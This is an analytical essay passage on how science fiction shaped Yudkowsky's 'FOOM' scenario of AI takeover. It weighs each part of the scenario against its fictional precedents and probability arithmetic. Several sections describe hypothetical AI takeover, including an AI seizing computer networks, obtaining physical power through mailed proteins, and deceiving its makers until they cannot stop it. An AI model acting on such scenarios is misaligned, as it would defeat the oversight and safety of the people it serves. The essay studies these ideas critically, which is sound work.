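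Vinge's fiction didn't commit him to one side, since he also used one of his own novels to illustrate how the Singularity might never happen. He suggested that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that a computer a million times as powerful would bring only twice the gain of one a thousand times as powerful. Large software projects would then fail, demand for better chips would dry up, and people would be left with software built up over thousands of years, as in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999). The novel illustrates diminishing returns in the same way that "Blood Music" illustrates the hard takeoff.

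After 1993 other novelists borrowed freely from Vinge. Broderick (2012) lists Vinge, Michael Swanwick, Iain M. Banks and Charles Stross as pioneers, and says the Singularity in their work usually begins with artificial intelligence. Not every novelist treated the idea reverently, and a character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds" (quoted in SF Encyclopedia).

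### Yudkowsky as a reader of Vinge

Yudkowsky has described reading Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987) as a teenager. "Staring into the Singularity" quotes a passage from the book, which comes from Vinge's introduction to "Bookworm, Run!" rather than from a story. In it, Vinge explains that he had tried to extrapolate technology straightforwardly and found himself falling into an abyss when he came to minds greater than ours.

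So Yudkowsky did cite a book of fiction, but he cited Vinge's commentary in it rather than a story. Before his debate with Hanson, he had learned through Vinge of Campbell's objection to a sequel about a clever chimpanzee. Yudkowsky later separated that objection from the idea of an intelligence explosion.

The collection's title story, "True Names" (1981), contains a rogue program. Its hackers face a mysterious opponent called the Mailman, who communicates only by text and with long delays. He turns out to be a security program that the American government forgot to shut down, and he answers slowly because he thinks slowly. The program has been growing quietly in the network for years, so the story depicts a soft takeoff.

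The evidence for the other stories is much weaker. Ryan's P-1 takes over other people's computers, and Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a self-improving AI might do the same. He didn't cite the novel, and he could have got the idea from a real event. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself onto thousands of computers across the internet within about a day, and newspapers all over the world reported it.

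## Which parts of the picture repeat a plot, and which have an argument of their own?

H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. It would have been wrong to dismiss atomic bombs because they came from a novel, but also wrong to rely on the novel for the details, since Wells's bombs went on exploding for days.

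People can make both mistakes about seed AI. Three questions about each part of Yudkowsky's 2008 claim help to avoid them:

1. Does it appear in earlier stories?
2. Is there an argument for it that would work just as well if nobody had written those stories?
3. Do the writers describe it in more detail than that argument supports?

The last three rows of the table apply the same questions to story elements that the seed AI writers mostly rejected.

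| Part | In earlier stories? | Argument without them? | Detail beyond the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Seldom, though Campbell's machines design their successor | Yes, an AI could be good at designing AI | Little |
| Explosive growth | Sometimes, as when Skynet learns at a geometric rate | Yes, if returns to research are high enough | Yes, that a soft takeoff needs "extremely narrow" conditions |
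| Speed | Often | Partly, from fast chips and spare hardware | Yes, a week or a few hours |
| Locality | Usually | Partly, because an early lead may compound | Yes, a small team in a basement |
| Lack of warning | Often | Partly, because a capable AI might hide | Yes, that nobody sees anything alarming beforehand |
| Physical power | Usually, because people have already connected the machine to weapons | Partly, because cells contain molecular factories | Yes, proteins by mail that work after a few attempts |
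| Rebellion out of resentment | Often | No | The writers left it out |
| Danger that begins with consciousness | Often | No | Vinge kept the word "awake" |
| A long war against robots | Sometimes | No | The writers left it out |

Each of the six parts of the claim appears in at least one of the eight awakening stories from Campbell to Vinge. Recursion is one of the rarest in the stories and has the strongest argument. The overnight rise and the unsuspecting makers are more common, and the arguments for them are weaker. The eight stories were chosen because they fit the subject, so they can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest which parts of the claim to examine most closely.

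### Resentful machines

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky called the idea of a machine that rebels out of resentment "outright silly". He argued that people resent exploitation because their ancestors lived in tribes where politics helped decide who got food and mates. Evolution took a very long time to build that instinct, and it won't appear in a program unless somebody puts it there.

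Yudkowsky described a conversation he kept having, in which somebody would say that retaliation is sometimes useful, so an AI would learn to retaliate. He would answer that an AI might retaliate as a means to some other goal, but wouldn't want to do it for its own sake. The difference affects how people should design an AI. If every mind were naturally selfish, an AI's makers would have to suppress its selfishness, which he thought hopeless with a mind that could rewrite itself. If selfishness instead came to humans through evolution, the makers can leave it out and concentrate on giving the AI good goals.

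Yudkowsky still thought an AI might try to exterminate humanity, but he guaranteed that it wouldn't make speeches about people becoming obsolete like the dinosaurs, something he said only "Evil Hollywood AIs" do.

This argument applies better to a hand-written seed AI than to today's language models. These models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of resentment and many stories about rebellious robots, and they can imitate both without having lived in a tribe. Yudkowsky's reason for ruling out rebellion is therefore weaker than it was, though this doesn't mean a model will rebel.

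The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on consciousness either. Good defined his machine by what it can do, and Yudkowsky measured optimization power by results, so an AI with no inner experience could meet both criteria. Vinge wrote of computers that are "awake", but his comparison of thinking speeds would hold even if they weren't conscious.

Yudkowsky's 2001 document also lists film clichés about AI, such as machines that understand all spoken English but have to ask what tears are. He thought two of the clichés were "fairly realistic", that a spaceship's computer can beat the whole crew at chess and that a newborn AI can take over the entire global computer network in five minutes. His only reason for the second was that humans are bad at network security. That is a decent reason to expect an AI to break into many computers, but not to expect it to break into all of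 them or to do it in five minutes. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, but they all had the same flaw in the same database software.

### Evidence from things that never happened

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they began by asking whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the name of the fallacy to a talk he gave in 2003.

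People can commit the fallacy without believing that the film's events happened. Yudkowsky observed that viewers of the Terminator films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. But when he said "Suppose we build a very smart AI", they asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing a historical case from another planet.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that storytellers can't say "I don't know". A forecaster might think the hero's weapon has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword and a 20% chance of being a crowbar, but a novelist has to pick one. Stories also have to be enjoyable. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and no other civilization replaces it.

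He also argued from information theory that people who start from a film skip most of the work, which is finding a possibility worth discussing. He called the question of whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to single out one among about 10^30. Someone with 98 bits has already narrowed them down to four. The figure of 100 is illustrative, since nobody has counted the possible futures.

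Yudkowsky had already collected some psychological evidence in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 15 and 45% among those who saw 65. In other experiments, paying people for accuracy or warning them about the effect made little or no difference. If an irrelevant number can do this, Yudkowsky asked, how much greater an effect should we expect from a whole book or television show? He was probably right that there is some effect, but we can't infer from experiments on numerical guesses how large it is for films.

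Yudkowsky caught himself committing the fallacy too. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, somebody cited a character from Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He concluded that the character's misfortunes weren't evidence, though Vinge's choice to write them might be a clue to Vinge's own forecast.

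Some critics were suspicious of this defence. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a hostile blog post, quotes a reader who called it "the latest gambit" of hard-core futurists to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. The suspicion is understandable, since these futurists had read so much science fiction themselves, but it doesn't make Yudkowsky's advice wrong. The advice also applies to his own side. He warns in his essay that a story's questionable assumptions often get "a short label", which makes them look like a single package, and FOOM is a short label for six claims.

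### How much does the argument for speed support?

The writers sometimes added speed without arguing for it. Good's paragraph gives no timescale and describes machines that design other machines. But *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises him as proposing that machines would make themselves smarter, "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind". The abstract of LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a draft for a planned article, starts by saying that AIs "could potentially" think faster, spread to new hardware and improve themselves. The next sentence describes an intelligence explosion as likely, and on "a very fast timescale". Neither text borrows from fiction, so writers can go beyond an argument without repeating a plot.

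Yudkowsky gave a general defence of startling forecasts on 9 December 2008, in an exchange that he and Hanson later published. His defence, which he called "antiprediction", was that a forecast can sound bold but rule out very little. He gave the example of a man in Australia who told a reporter that his odds of winning a new lottery were fifty-fifty, because "either I win or I don't". "You won't win" would sound like a bold prediction to this man, even though almost every combination of balls is a losing one. Similarly, Yudkowsky's prediction that aliens won't have a sense of humour sounds like a specific claim about aliens, but he meant only that humour is one rare feature among all those a mind might have.

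He thought a takeoff in less than a week was the same kind of claim, since human timescales aren't special for a computer.

The comparison fails because a lottery machine is built to give every combination the same chance, and nobody knows which takeoff lengths are equally likely. Suppose a takeoff could last anywhere from an hour to a thousand years. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a week is about 32%. If every year is equally likely, it is about 0.002%. Yudkowsky's antiprediction works only with something like the first assumption, which is itself a substantial claim about how takeoffs behave. He admitted that the antiprediction was "a pretty naive version" of his case.

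The antiprediction argument is still useful against anyone who assumes, without a reason, that a takeoff must take decades, but it doesn't particularly support the claim that a takeoff would take a week.

### Warning and the basement

Yudkowsky's forecast is less like a film than it first appears. In both, the makers don't see trouble coming, which is partly a storyteller's device to make the plot more exciting. But in most films somebody finds out in time to fight back, because the plot needs a fight, and Yudkowsky's forecast leaves that part out.

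It also has an argument that doesn't come from fiction: a capable AI might behave well until its makers can't stop it. But this argument applies only once an AI can plan the deception and carry it out. It doesn't imply that the earlier stages will be invisible, and so far they haven't been.

The lone project in a basement looks the most like a plot. Mad scientists in fiction have worked alone at least since *Frankenstein*, and a single student sets P-1 loose. Yudkowsky's arguments for locality don't require a basement, and his 2021 scenario begins inside a rich company. The basement version also assumes a small budget, a tiny staff and secrecy, and each of these assumptions needs its own argument.

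The basement may have come from the Singularity Institute's own situation rather than from fiction, though. In 2001 the institute was a small group that planned to build a seed AI privately, so its members had an obvious reason to think a small group could do it. The basement also sharpened the theoretical question of whether an AI could take off with almost no outside help. If it could, trade and suppliers wouldn't hold it back, a point Hanson disputed. The basement was a reasonable way to test the principle, but a poor forecast of who would build the most capable systems.

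### Hanson on bias

Hanson also thought that the picture came partly from the way people think, but he blamed psychology more than novels. On 26 November 2008 he wrote about a review article in *Science* in which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reported that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space or socially. For example, students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to happen further in the future. People also take bigger risks when a bet is further away.

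Hanson concluded that we are "primed" to see history as marching towards a global conflict with a united, alien enemy, and that we neglect the less dramatic possibility of trillions of odd future creatures who mostly get along. He added that a bias towards seeing something doesn't mean it isn't there, though it "should sure give us pause".

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had reversed the bias instead of correcting it. Even if people are too ready to believe a scenario with nine features, it doesn't follow that all nine are false. If each has an even chance of being true, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one is false, but only a 0.2% chance that all of them are. He added that Hanson's peaceful future, with its many quirky creatures and varied local cultures, was a detailed scenario too. Hanson answered that people seem to keep adding compatible details to a scenario no matter how many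 it already has, though he granted that the article had no data that directly tested this.

The bias also affects Hanson's side of the debate. He listed too much reliance on trends and theories as one of its symptoms, and his own forecast rested on a trend drawn from about four jumps in economic growth.

In December he suggested another bias, the "bad guy bias", which makes people care more about harm when they can blame somebody for it, so that they pay more attention to murder than to car accidents. He expected it to make people worry too much about evil aliens and too little about unintentional disasters. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people kept asking him about terrorists who might build an AI when they should have been asking how well-meaning projects go wrong. The bias explains the resentful robots in films well, but it is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's argument because the disaster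 he usually describes is an accident.

### The rapture of the nerds

Some American Christians believe in the Rapture, when God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. Critics of the Singularity have long called it "the rapture of the nerds". The joke implies that believers in the Singularity have replaced God with a computer and kept the rest of the story.

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compares popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He identifies three features of the religious writing: people feel alienated from the present world, they long for a heavenly one, and they expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in the popular books, whose authors hope to copy their minds into machines and become immortal.

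Geraci's religious comparison fits writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil much better than it fits the 2008 debate. None of his three features is among the six parts of FOOM, and a person could accept FOOM without hoping for immortality. But the early Singularity Institute had something like faith. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky admits that he once thought of the future as indestructible. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he believed the Singularity was "invulnerable" because it would be too smart to go wrong. The religious comparison describes this belief well, though he later gave it up.

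More recent critics have extended the comparison to fears as well as hopes. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on a Social Science Research Council site, applies Geraci's idea to current hopes that technology will repair the body and free the mind. It also retells the usual prediction of disaster, in which superintelligence is a "quasi-magical entity", and then turns to a list of predicted dates for the apocalypse.

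A list of failed predictions is a fair reason to distrust anyone who names a date and offers no mechanism. Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, points out that novelists, scientists and futurists have been predicting that human-level AI is imminent since the middle of the last century, and many of their dates have passed. But a list of human extinction predictions could never include a correct one, because nobody would be left to add it. Failed predictions are also better evidence about dates than about mechanisms. Good was wrong about 1978, but the missed date did not make his argument any stronger or weaker.

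According to Religion News Service, the technology critic Adam Becker thinks that people who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem, since both make the technology look enormously powerful. His examples include *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He may be right about whom the prediction helps, which is a reason to check the claims of people who profit from it, but that doesn't make the prediction false.

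In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Grba combines the religious and literary criticisms. He argues that science fiction can make certain ideas attractive to engineers whether or not they are valid, and can crowd out alternatives. He also writes that it may provide metaphors for thought experiments but not reliable forecasts, because it is drama for popular consumption. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same complaints in his essay, and ends by saying that other people's stories stop readers from using their own imaginations.

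Grba's most relevant objection, which doesn't concern literature, is that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains how a superintelligent program might take over the world but not how such a program would come to exist. This is unfair to the book, which has a chapter on possible routes to superintelligence. But it is the right kind of objection because it claims that a step in the argument is missing, which tracing an idea's origins can't show.

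The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of its origin. But a belief's origin does matter when someone has no other reason to hold it. People who expect a takeoff to last a weekend only because it does in a story should become less confident when they notice this. Campbell wrote in 1932 about AI helping to design better AI, but that shouldn't make people less confident if they expect it because they have watched it happen.

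The opposite mistake is to accept the whole picture because one part is well argued. Someone convinced by Good's reasoning about machines that design machines may hear the result called FOOM and also accept that it would take a week and happen in a basement, though Good's reasoning supports neither claim.

### Five parts at 70%

Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter explains why people find such packages convincing. In one study, forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although adding an event can never make a prediction more probable.

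A writer for The New Atlantis (2009), who heard Yudkowsky lecture on this "conjunction fallacy", objected that plausible doesn't mean probable. The two do differ, but people make the same mistake when they bet. In an experiment Yudkowsky cites, 125 students could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of these students, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't be more likely.

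An AI takeover of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2008 requires explosive growth, speed, locality, lack of warning and physical power. (Recursion isn't listed separately because it is the main route to explosive growth.) If, purely for illustration, each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. On these assumptions, someone who finds each part likely should still consider the whole scenario unlikely.

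However, some parts make others more or less likely. Speed makes a head start more valuable and leaves outsiders less time to notice, so it makes locality and lack of warning more likely. Other parts conflict; for example, an AI that has to wait three days for its proteins can't have nanotechnology within hours. The table shows how much the answer depends on these connections.

| Assumption | Chance |
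|---|---|
| Five independent parts at 70% each | 17% |
| 70% for the first part, then 90% for each later part if all the earlier ones are true | 46% |
| All five parts are true together or false together | 70% |
| Three independent routes to the same outcome, at 17% each | 42% |
| Three routes that share their first part and are otherwise independent | 39% |

In the last two rows, the outcome can happen in more than one way. Yudkowsky relied on this in his post on antiprediction, which summed up his case in three slogans about computers that do the research, the steep rise from chimpanzees to humans, and an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much hardware. He thought a hard takeoff could follow even if only one of them was right. If each had an independent 30% chance of being enough by itself, the chance that at least one was enough would be about 66%.

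But the three slogans could easily all be wrong for the same reason. If returns to intelligence diminish sharply, an AI gains less from both research and extra hardware. Even if one of the slogans is right, it supports a fast takeoff but not locality or the power to build things.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in a sceptic's favour. Anyone can split a claim into ten steps instead of five, give each 70%, and bring the total down to 3%. The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

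Reassurances can also depend on several claims all being true. Yudkowsky warned about arguments that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one could be fatal. If the five claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 59%.

Finally, a disaster could happen without all five parts. An AI could become dangerous over several years, in several companies at once and in full view of the public. That would require only two of the parts, explosive growth and physical power. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 49%, nearly three times the chance of all five.
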